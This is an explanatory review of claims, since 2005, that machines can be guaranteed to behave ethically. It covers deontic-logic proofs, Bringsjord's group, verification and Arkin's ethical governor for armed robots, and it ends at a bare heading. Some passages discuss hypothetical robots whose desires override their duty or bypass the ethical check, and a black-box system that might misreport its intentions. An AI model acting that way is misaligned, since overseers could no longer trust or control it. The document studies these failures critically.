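# Guarantees of ethical behaviour in machine ethics: what was claimed since 2005, how it was tested and what became of it

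## What would it mean to guarantee that a machine behaves ethically?

Machine ethics is research that tries to build ethical standards into a machine's own decisions. It differs from the ethics of technology in the usual sense, which concerns what people do with machines. A hospital that forbids its staff to use a faulty infusion pump is applying ethics to people. A robot that withholds an injection because it has worked out for itself that it must not give it would be a case of machine ethics. Since about 2005 researchers have built a fair number of such robots and programs, most of them small, and have made claims of very different strength about how they will behave. The strongest are guarantee claims, that a system will always, provably or verifiably act within a stated ethical standard.

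Before machine ethics was a field, Isaac Asimov wrote stories about robots that obey three laws, and the philosopher Peter Danielson programmed "virtuous" players for computer games. The people working on machine ethics first met as a group in the autumn of 2005, when Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired a symposium on it for AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The technical report that AAAI (2005) published from the symposium contains nineteen papers, on subjects ranging from the legal status of a non-biological machine to a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles. The following summer, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the field with eight articles. In *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) stated the aim as a machine whose decisions follow an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles.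 They expected ethicists to keep moving towards consensus about dilemmas, leaving machine ethicists to codify the results.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), writing in the same issue, were less sure that there was anything settled to codify. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, they wrote that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a guarantee needs a standard to hold the machine to.

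Machine ethics has stayed small. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), a talk by a roboticist who built several ethical robots, still describes the field as basic research and finds no ethical robots in real-world use. The related field of AI alignment is much larger. According to *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025), machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques to make AI behave as people intend. The two fields overlap, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik think neither is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour.

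### Four kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical machine" can mean several things, and most writers in the field sort them with a scheme by the philosopher James Moor. He set it out in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, published in the 2006 special issue, and gave examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and the aircraft device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. Neither represents any ethical principle. An explicit ethical agent represents such principles, processes ethical information about a situation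 and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor imagined a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and must decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor wanted the field to aim at explicit agents, because full agents were too much to hope for and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". Implicit agents are more attractive, though, if the aim is a guarantee. In their survey of the field, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) call it clearly better to build implicit agents where possible, because designers can evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances about them in advance. Explicit ethical reasoning becomes necessary when the setting is too complex or unpredictable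 for designers to do this. So the machines that most need their own ethical reasoning are also the hardest to give assurances about, because nobody can list beforehand the situations they will face.

### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Many attempts to give such assurances start from deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The last two can be defined in terms of the first. If O*p* means "it ought to be the case that *p*", then *p* is forbidden when O(not *p*) holds, and permitted when O(not *p*) does not hold. For example, if *p* stands for "the patient receives more than the maximum dose", a hospital's rule against overdosing becomes O(not *p*).

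*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) explains standard deontic logic to non-specialists. In this logic, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case, and one axiom is that if O*p*, then not O(not *p*). Whatever is obligatory is therefore also permitted, and a consistent ethical code (the rules or principles people choose for the machine) cannot require both an act and its omission. Standard deontic logic does not represent agents, so O*p* does not specify who should bring *p* about. For robots, researchers therefore turned to richer logics with an operator for "this agent sees to it that *p*".

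An ethical guarantee depends heavily on how a robot handles cases its rules do not cover. A robot allowed to do anything it cannot prove forbidden can take an action nobody thought of, whereas one that must first prove an action permitted cannot. Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute chose the second, stricter approach. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal to apply ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites recent work that still classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then checks the system's behaviour against that classification.

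### Verification and validation

This kind of checking is called formal verification. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe it as assessing whether a specification written in formal logic is true of a system. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. One way to check it is to describe the system in logic and derive the specification from that description as a theorem. Another is model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a model of the system for one that violates the specification. If there is none, the model satisfies the specification.

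One reason Bringsjord and colleagues gave for preferring proof to testing is that a robot may pass a thousand trials and fail the next one. However, a proof applies only to a model of the robot. Some tools narrow the gap between the two by checking the actual program. Java Pathfinder, for instance, explores all the execution paths of a Java program. Even then, the program's surroundings have to be simplified into a model, because a model checker needs a finite number of states and a real room has infinitely many.

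Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the system are what people actually wanted. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) identifies a problem with each. In a robot that scores its options by numerical utilities, a typo that leaves the code syntactically valid could completely reverse the robot's priorities. Verification against an independent specification should catch that error. Validating that the priorities were right in the first place takes expensive experiments, so the field tends to use set dilemmas instead. Some authors don't distinguish between the two terms. Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, the report of a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, define "verification and validation" jointly as formal proof that a moral system has the intended properties.

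The Dagstuhl report also explains why guarantee claims are concentrated in work on explicit rules. Designers can constrain a machine with such rules or train it on examples of good and bad decisions. Explicit rules are suited, at least in principle, to formal verification. Training does not require a complete moral theory, but people still have to find a way to test the result, and the machine may be unable to explain its choices.

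### The form of a guarantee

Whatever the method, a guarantee of ethical behaviour has the form of a conditional:

*If the inputs are true, the model of the world is accurate, the specification matches what people meant, and nothing bypasses the mechanism that enforces it, then the machine will behave as people meant it to.*

An invented example illustrates the four conditions. A robot gives patients a painkiller on a hospital ward, which allows each patient at most 4,000 mg in any 24 hours. Before each dose, the robot adds up the amount the patient has had in the past 24 hours, *T*, and gives the new dose, *d*, only if *T* + *d* ≤ 4,000.

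The proof that the robot never exceeds the ceiling is short. The total starts at zero and rises only when the robot gives a dose, and the test blocks any dose that would take it above 4,000. Between doses the total stays level or falls, as older doses drop out of the 24-hour window. With fixed dose sizes and time counted in whole hours, a model checker could reach the same result by checking every possible situation. We can now consider what happens when each condition fails on its own.

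**The inputs are false.** A nurse gives 1,000 mg by hand and forgets to log it. The robot's record shows 3,000 mg when the patient has had 4,000, so the next dose of 1,000 passes the test and brings the patient's actual total to 5,000. Dennis and Slavkovik note that machine ethicists generally assume the ethical reasoner will receive rich and sometimes subtle information, but seldom state this assumption. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes one design in which the agent relies on outside components to label which of its possible actions involve which ethical principles. If they mislabel an action, the agent reasons correctly from false information. Winfield stated the condition openly for his own robots in a talk reported by Elektor, saying that the method works "providing the robot can sense the world sufficiently well" and can reflect what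 it senses accurately in its internal model.

**The model is inaccurate.** The proof assumes that the patient receives the dose the robot orders. If a worn pump delivers a fifth too much, a patient who is due four doses of 1,000 mg receives 4,800 mg, even though every order is recorded and every sum is correct. An assumption can also hold for years and then fail. Moor's example was a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year, which was harmless until 2000 and faulty from then on, although its code had not changed. In machine ethics, Dennis and Slavkovik report that the rescue rates a model checker calculated for one ethical robot differed greatly from those in the laboratory, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

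A robot can obey its specification without doing what people meant. If the rule sets a ceiling of 4,000 mg on a painkiller, the robot can obey it and still give 4,000 mg to a patient with a damaged liver, for whom that is far too much. It can also obey the rule by giving nobody anything, which leaves the ward in pain, so a code for such a robot needs obligations as well as prohibitions. Dennis and Slavkovik make the same reservation about a logic-based system from Rensselaer, whose reasoning counts as correct so long as the concepts people supply capture the values of the community it serves. Those concepts are hard to supply, and the Dagstuhl report found no complete formalisation of common-sense morality.

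**Something bypasses the mechanism.** The pump has a service mode that lets a technician run it directly. If someone leaves it on, orders reach the pump without passing the test. Researchers have designed systems with this kind of failure in mind. The ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks those that fail, sits between the planning software and the hardware so that it can intercept commands. The Rensselaer group went further and argued that ethical reasoning belongs at the operating-system level.

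The proof is correct in all of these cases. It concerns only *T*, *d* and the number 4,000, and what it establishes about them remains true even when the patient is harmed. A better proof would help with some of the four cases more than others. Engineers can sometimes verify that no path through the software avoids the check. But the pump's accuracy has to be measured, the logging of doses depends on ward routine, and whether 4,000 mg was the right rule is a question for doctors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, expresses the same reservation about agents built from large language models. It recommends presenting formal verification of an agent's plans as a partial guarantee that depends on the completeness of the specification, "not a blanket safety assurance".

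### From "ensure" to "minimally unethical"

The wording of guarantees in machine ethics varies widely in strength. Bringsjord and colleagues use some of the strongest when they ask how to "ensure that the robots in question always behave in an ethically correct manner", and they answer that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible. They define their objective in much weaker terms, as a method that "maximizes the probability that a robot R behaves in certifiably ethical fashion". "Certifiably" still sets a high standard, since they use it to mean having a proof, for every meaningful action, that the action is at least permissible.

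"Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour", by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, presents verifiably ethical behaviour as a goal. The paper studies a consequence engine, a component that simulates the results of each available action and selects the least harmful. For this engine, the abstract describes a method "allowing us to verify the correctness of its ethical decision-making". The claim is now about how the robot chooses rather than what it does, and a robot can choose correctly on the information it has and still fail to prevent harm.

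Charisi and colleagues describe one of the more modest guarantees. The agent in their example picks the action that is "minimally unethical with respect to the given ethical policy". This standard allows for cases where every option is bad, and it depends on a policy that somebody else supplied.

In their survey *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik ask what it would mean to build a system that knows right from wrong and then ensure that it cannot do wrong. The title alone would place the survey above all of these, but they do not say that anyone has built such a system. It plays on Mark Twain's remark that man's knowledge of right and wrong proves his intellectual superiority to other creatures, while his ability to do wrong proves his moral inferiority to any that cannot. After reviewing six systems or families of systems, Dennis and Slavkovik conclude that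 practical machine ethics is "still in its infancy", with some convergence in methods and a consensus about "the need for strong assurances of correct reasoning". They write that model checking can verify that a suitably built system always chooses in line with a given code of ethics, "based on the information that it has".

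## Can a robot be held to actions that are proved permissible?

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, led by the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, has tried for most of the field's history to ensure ethical behaviour through proof. An early paper, *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, appeared in the 2005 symposium report from AAAI. A year later Bringsjord and colleagues presented the idea as a general method, in which robots should perform an action only if it can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected.

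The proofs were meant to establish that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". That exception is wide, because many of the hardest ethical cases are conflicts between obligations.

People first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and his co-authors expressed no preference among ethical theories and would let overseers mix them, for example with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based one for mercy killing. Logicians translate the code into formulas and add general truths, such as facts about the order of moments in time, and a description of the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then tries to derive from all this that a proposed action is permissible. If the prover can't settle the question, the robot stops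 and consults its overseers, who work on the problem with an interactive reasoning program. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a talk on the same proposal, Bringsjord (2006) explained that people have to help "because machines are such dim reasoners". Machines have become far better at finding proofs since then, but in a hospital the delay from stopping to ask can itself do harm.

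The group had three reasons for relying on logic. Ethicists already state their theories in sentences and reason from them, logic had served computer science well, and proof seemed a better way to establish trust than testing. In his talk, Bringsjord said "Logic is our only hope". In the paper, he and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that they saw no other approach that would work, without claiming that none existed. Proof doesn't replace testing, because somebody still has to check the premises about the hospital.

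### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated the method with an imaginary hospital in 2020, where teams of robots and software agents deliver much of the care. Two robots work overnight in the intensive care unit. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose medication is very expensive. Each robot can take one action that most people would condemn. R1 can end H1's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 can delay H2's medication to save the hospital money. The paper labels these actions *term* and *delay*.

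The four candidate codes are J, O, J* and O*. (O here is a code, not the operator for "ought".) Under J, a harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to see to it that *term* happens. Under O, which is closer to common sense, R2 ought to see to it that *delay* does not happen. J* is J plus an obligation on R2 to delay the medication. O* is O plus an obligation on R1 not to end life support.

The group wrote these codes in a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has separate operators for "this agent ought to see to it that" and "this agent sees to it that". They then ranked the four possible outcomes, using marks rather than numbers to avoid suggesting that anyone must measure utility.

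| R1 | R2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the medication on time | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the medication | − |
| ends life support | gives the medication on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays the medication | −!! (worst) |

The codes specify what the robots ought to do, while the ranking concerns what they actually do. To connect the two, the group assumed that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it does see to P. The codes as written contain only simple obligations, so the reader has to treat those as stringent.

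With this in place, the group asked of each code whether the best outcome follows from it.

| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Outcomes left open | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no obligation) | −! or −!! | no |
| O | (no obligation) | give the medication on time | +!! or −! | no |
| J* | end life support | delay the medication | −!! | no |
| O* | keep life support on | give the medication on time | +!! | yes |

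The proof for O* takes only a few lines. O* includes O, which says that R2 ought not to delay the medication, and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. By the assumption, both robots do as they ought, so H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the medication, a combination ranked +!!. O alone covers only R2, so the best outcome is possible but doesn't follow from it.

Bringsjord and colleagues concluded that under O* "neither robot can perform a misdeed". The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the assumption about stringent obligations. Without that assumption, O* yields only two statements, both about what the robots ought to do rather than what they will do. A robot with a software bug has the same obligations as one without. The group remarked that the assumption has the form of a known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, and left its proof to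 people working with an interactive system. This similarity of form is no evidence that a particular robot does what it ought. That depends on how engineers have built it, so the robots' compliance is a premise of the proof.

People also supply the codes and the ranking. The ranking leaves out the five patients waiting for organs, and saving them is the only argument for J, so anyone who accepts the ranking has already rejected J. The group would hardly object, since they want people to choose the code and hoped that the overseers would choose O*. The prover's contribution is to show that O leaves a gap and O* does not. Anyone can see this at a glance when there are two rules, but a prover could be very useful when there are thousands.

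In the published version of the paper, Bringsjord and colleagues report that they "successfully implemented and demonstrated" the approach. For this example, they implemented only the reasoning, which they invited readers to repeat with any standard theorem prover. When 2020 came, hospitals had surgical robots that a surgeon steered from a console, wheeled robots that carried medicines and linen, and cabinets that dispensed drugs, but they did not leave decisions about life support to robots.

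### When people break their duties

Bringsjord and colleagues ended their paper with three problems for their own method. One is that robots will work alongside people, who sometimes fail to do what they ought. The two target conditions describe robots that never do wrong and include no instructions for a situation in which somebody already has. To show how difficult such situations are for a logic, the group used a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It arises in standard deontic logic, which has three axioms:

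- **A1.** Every tautology of ordinary logic.
- **A2.** O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ). If it ought to be that P implies Q, then if P ought to be the case, so ought Q.
- **A3.** OP → not O(not P). P and its opposite cannot both be obligatory.

The logic also has two rules of inference. The first lets us infer Q from P and P → Q. The second lets us infer OP, that P ought to be true, if we have proved P as a theorem, but not if P merely happens to be true.

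In the paradox, Jones is a surgeon. Let *s* stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that the surgery will take place".

1. O*s*. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if Jones performs it, Jones tells the patient.
3. not *s* → O(not *t*). If Jones does not perform it, Jones ought not to tell the patient.
4. not *s*. Jones does not perform it.

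This situation is ordinary, and the group thought it had probably occurred in some hospital. But A2 turns line 2 into O*s* → O*t*, which with line 1 gives O*t*. Lines 3 and 4 give O(not *t*). By A3, O*t* implies that O(not *t*) is false, so the two results contradict each other.

This would be dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Once Jones has skipped the surgery, the robot could prove every action permissible, including *term*. Logics that handle broken duties already existed in 2006, and the group was trying to mechanise them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses an "ought" that ties each obligation to a situation, and reports that it blocks the standard list of contradictions.

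A more expressive logic usually makes proofs slower to find. The hospital example hardly tests this, as it has only two named robots and two actions. Even Asimov's First Law requires a logic that can refer to all robots, all humans and all states of affairs, and somebody has to specify which states of affairs injure whom. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that the code, the general truths and the facts about a robot's surroundings would total no more than four million formulas, and they thought that provers could already handle sets of that size quickly enough. The group's 2017 simulations used a richer logic but only 39 formulas in one case and 38 in the other, about a hundred thousandth of the estimated maximum, and each case took a second or two.

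The remaining problem is that people may be unable to formulate a code at all. Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that their approach "is impotent" in that case. They recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. This advice is sensible, but it limits the method to cases where people already know what they want from the robot.

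### Medics, prisoners and temptation

The programme's next large funder was the US Office of Naval Research, which gave a six-year grant for work on moral competence in robots. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led the project, with partners at Rensselaer and Brown University. In an account that Rensselaer published, Bringsjord says that no finite set of rules written in advance can anticipate every scenario in war, so a robot must be able to reason about new ones. The account's example is a robot medic carrying urgent medication to a field hospital when it comes across a marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may apply traction, which will be very painful but may prevent fatal bleeding.

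The planned system has four layers. The lowest is a fast, shallow check modelled on the software framework behind IBM's Watson. If it finds that a case calls for ethical reasoning, the second layer looks for a similar past decision. The third and fourth layers use increasingly powerful logics. The third uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which can express what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends as well as what it ought to do. The layers connect to DIARC, a robot control system that Scheutz's laboratory was developing further with the Rensselaer group.

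Much of what the group built ran in simulation. Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, made a two-dimensional simulated world called PAGI World. In one demonstration, a robot has a duty to help all injured soldiers and finds two of them, but has only one medical kit. The robot uses the calculus to recognise the dilemma and look for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. The demonstration begins to address the "ties and conflicts" that the 2006 conditions had set aside.

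The group also used real robots. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), a set of lecture slides, reproduces pages of a 2014 paper on akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. In the paper's definition, an akratic agent believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows that it cannot do both. It does what it desires because the desire overrides the belief, and later believes that it should have done otherwise. The group formalised this definition and demonstrated it on a pair of robots that faced a temptation to violate the principles of just war. They concluded that a poorly engineered robot could be akratic. Such a robot has the right belief about its duty but acts against it, a possibility that the hospital example had excluded by assumption.

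### Ethics in the operating system

If a robot's desires can override its beliefs about duty, some route from the desires to the motors must bypass the ethical check. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) proposed closing such routes by building an ethical layer into every robot's operating system, between all its higher-level software and its sensors and motors. Every plan would have to pass through this layer, and ideally so would every change to the software. They regard the 2006 method as a form of the weaker alternative, which checks each software module separately.

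They demonstrated the difference with a robot caring for a poor patient. An "empathy" module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs, and another module records that the patient needs money. According to the robot's own knowledge, it can meet this need only by giving the patient money, which it must first get by selling drugs or through some legal activity. No legal activity is available to it, selling drugs is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when checked alone, but an ordinary theorem prover given all the statements together finds them inconsistent.

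The example clearly shows why separate checks are not enough, but it has only nine statements and no operating system. One of the nine is that the robot does take care of the patient's needs, so here too the premises include the robot's compliance with an obligation. Finding an inconsistency also does not determine what the robot should do for the patient. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested that the robot could discard the offending module or look for the smallest change that makes the statements consistent.

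They acknowledged that their design for the Navy project failed their own requirement, because the robot consults the ethical layers only when it believes that a situation is ethically charged. They also said that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. They compared ethical controls above the operating system to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can often disable with instructions from the internet. Somebody would also have to verify the ethical layer itself, and they noted that very few people are trained to do this.

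### Killing as a side effect

The group's most detailed demonstration concerns the doctrine of double effect, a principle from moral philosophy. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be impermissible. In a 2017 paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned this into conditions that a program can check. An action must not be forbidden, and its net benefit must exceed a set threshold. The agent must intend a good effect and no bad one, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left for later a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires reasoning about what would happen if things were different, which they judged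 too hard to compute.

They tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which kills that person and stops the trolley. To find out whether the death is a means of saving the two, the program removes every statement that mentions the third person and checks whether the two are still safe. They are still safe if the agent switches the trolley, because it leaves their track whether or not anyone is on the other one, but not if the agent pushes, because nothing else stops the trolley. The program therefore allowed switching and rejected pushing, as the doctrine requires, and this was the only condition on which the two cases differed.

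This goes well beyond the hospital example, because the program works out the physical consequences of each action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord still chose the decisive values, counting each death as −1 and setting the threshold at 0.5. They also typed in the obligation to save the two people, although they would have preferred the agent to derive it from something more basic. The agent then intends to save them because a rule built into the calculus derives an intention from an obligation and the agent's belief in it.

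Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped that others would attach the program as a layer to systems of any kind, including neural networks. The layer must know what the system intends, which its actions alone don't reveal. Suppose two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person, but the second has learned to like killing dogs. The doctrine of double effect permits the first car's action but not the second's. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accepted that nobody could verify a complete black box in this way, and that asking it about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. The problem is more serious because the program treats the condition on bad intentions as met whenever it cannot derive such an intention. An incomplete record of the system's intentions therefore makes the program more likely to permit the action. The 2006 rule is stricter, because it requires a proof before a robot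 may act.

The program also could not handle uncertainty, which the group addressed separately in *Strength Factors* (2017), a system for attaching degrees of uncertainty to statements in this kind of logic. Finding proofs remained difficult. Thirteen years after the original proposal, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) offered only sketches of an algorithm to help with some aspects of proof-finding.

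### Fifteen years on

By 2021 the group was proposing to put its work into guns, using an AI that locks a weapon when firing it would be unethical (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*). They based their confidence on "well over 15 years" of developing technology to ensure that artificial agents are ethically correct. Their evidence was two "confessedly simple" simulations, run on an Apple laptop. In one, the program proved in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's gun. In the other, it took three seconds to prove, using the doctrine of double effect, that it must not lock the guns of police officers about to shoot the attacker.

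Both proofs start from statements about what the people involved know, want and intend. A real gun would have to detect these things within moments, in a car park, from someone with a strong motive to deceive it. The paper lists knowledge of a person's intentions among the requirements for such an AI, but the simulations do not test whether any sensor could provide it. The proposed defence against hackers removing the AI was again to build the ethical controls in at a lower level, this time in hardware that nobody can alter, but this remained future work.

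Another of the group's 2021 papers, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola), makes one of the strongest claims in the whole programme. In its four-step summary of the approach, people choose an ethical theory, a theorem prover automates the reasoning, engineers build that reasoning into a robot's operating system, and they install the system in a physical robot. The intended result is a machine that "can be formally verified to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". The paper adds that only the operating-system layer guarantees that the chosen theory stays in force, so the claim depends on the part of the programme that the laboratory had been unable to build into healthcare or military robots in 2015. The paper's own contribution is more modest and practical. It addresses how robots that receive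 contradictory reports from other machines should decide which to believe, since such reports are one way a guarantee's inputs can be false.

The RAIR Lab lists further publications in this direction up to 2022, on ethical decisions under uncertainty and on conflicting testimony. It has put several of its provers online, along with the axioms for the trolley simulations, so outsiders could rerun much of this work, but nobody outside the group appears to have published a rerun. Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts, a partner in the Navy project, is the clearest case of outside involvement. Two other teams had written programs for the doctrine of double effect before the 2017 paper, but they worked independently and used logic programming instead.

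Other designs still check a machine's actions against explicit rules about obligation. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a proposal for monitoring how a system behaves over time, describes several recent ones, including GRACE, in which learned components assess risks and a separate symbolic part uses logic to reason about what is obligatory. Unlike the Rensselaer method, these designs don't require writing out everything about the world in formulas, but their conclusions about what is permissible depend on risk assessments that no proof covers.

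## Did the ethical governor show that an armed robot can obey the laws of war?

From 2006 to 2009 the US Army funded a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, to keep armed robots within the laws of war. Arkin's team let an ordinary control program propose actions and put a check, the ethical governor, between that program and the weapons. Bringsjord's group, by contrast, wanted a robot to prove that an action is permissible before taking it.

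Armed forces already have a code, so Arkin did not have to choose an ethical theory. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. An attack must serve a military purpose, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to that purpose. Rules of engagement add instructions for a particular mission and must comply with the law.

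Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, told the Army that his team had "successfully completed all of the goals" of the project, which were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. He described the hoped-for result more cautiously, as robots that "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do" under great stress. The team built the governor and ran it in simulation. Those runs show that a program can apply rules based on the laws of war to facts it is given, but not that a robot in a real war could find out those facts, which is much of the legal difficulty.

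### A second opinion before firing

The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within bounds. Arkin's team called their version a "deliberate bottleneck" that would "force a second opinion". When the controller proposes lethal force, the governor tests the proposal against a set of constraints. It then either passes the command to the hardware or replaces it with a non-lethal one. If it blocks an attack, it also reports the constraint responsible, so the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

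The team's formal requirement was that no response reaching the hardware may belong to *U*, the set of all unethical lethal responses. This has the form of a guarantee, but it is hard to meet because the governor must identify the members of *U*. Once it can do that, it only has to replace each of them with doing nothing.

The governor does this with constraints, each of which is a record with several fields. One of the team's examples protects cultural property:

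| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | prohibition |
| Origin | laws of war |
| Active | yes |
| Brief description | no attacks close to cultural property |
| Full description | the protection of buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and so on |
| Logical form | the robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

The program evaluates only the logical form of each constraint; the descriptions explain its decisions to people. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory and can be changed only with two people's permission, while rules of engagement go into short-term memory for one mission. Each time the controller proposes an action, a separate part of the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility".

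The governor allows an attack only if all of these conditions hold, in this order:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. There is a way to carry out the attack that keeps civilian harm within the limit for that target.

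The fourth condition makes the governor stricter than a rule that allows whatever is permissible, because a robot with no order that covers the target holds its fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insisted on this condition in a companion paper, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, where they wrote, "Permissibility alone is inadequate."

Missing information has the opposite effect on prohibitions, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when the governor has a statement that triggers it. If a hospital is on no map and no sensor has recognised it, the rule protecting hospitals will not block an attack on it. Missing information therefore leads the governor to block an attack only when it concerns the governor's orders, not its surroundings.

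For the last condition, the program discards any available way of attacking that would break a prohibition and searches the rest for the one expected to do the least harm. It then uses a table that weighs the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5, against the expected collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
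| 1 (lowest) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The team called these values "purely hypothetical" and also made up the damage figures behind the estimates, which is reasonable in a prototype. But people made the whole judgement about how many civilian deaths a target is worth when they set the values in the table, before the program ran. At level 5 the program still minimises the harm, but the table no longer rules out any attack for causing too much of it.

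### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software. The aircraft looked for enemy forces along a fixed route. The team ran a variety of situations and described two in detail. In both, they set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first case, the aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. The controller orders an attack. The governor has statements that the target is in the zone, that the robot has identified it and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last two trigger the prohibition in the example above, and the governor suppresses the attack. Arkin and his colleagues based this case on a news report from September 2006 that the US military had declined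 to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the program reached the same decision as the military. It did so because the team had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks before the program ran, a classification that a military lawyer might want to discuss.

In the second scenario, the aircraft finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and there is an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The program finds a way to attack that spares both buildings, but none that removes all risk to civilians. Military necessity is at level 2, which permits low collateral damage, so the governor allows the attack even though it may kill anyone in the taxi.

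This result depends on a single number. At level 1 the table forbids even low damage, so the governor would have suppressed the same attack. The published procedure also compares only ways of attacking. It has no step for considering whether the taxi might drive off if the aircraft waited ten minutes. A human commander would probably think of that.

Both runs came out as the team intended, which is evidence that the program follows its rules. They are weak evidence about anything broader, because the people who wrote the rules also wrote the scenarios, and neither scenario included an unexpected case. The tests of the companion program, which advises operators of their responsibilities before a mission, were similar. One experimenter played an inexperienced user and checked that the right warnings came up.

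### The major assumption

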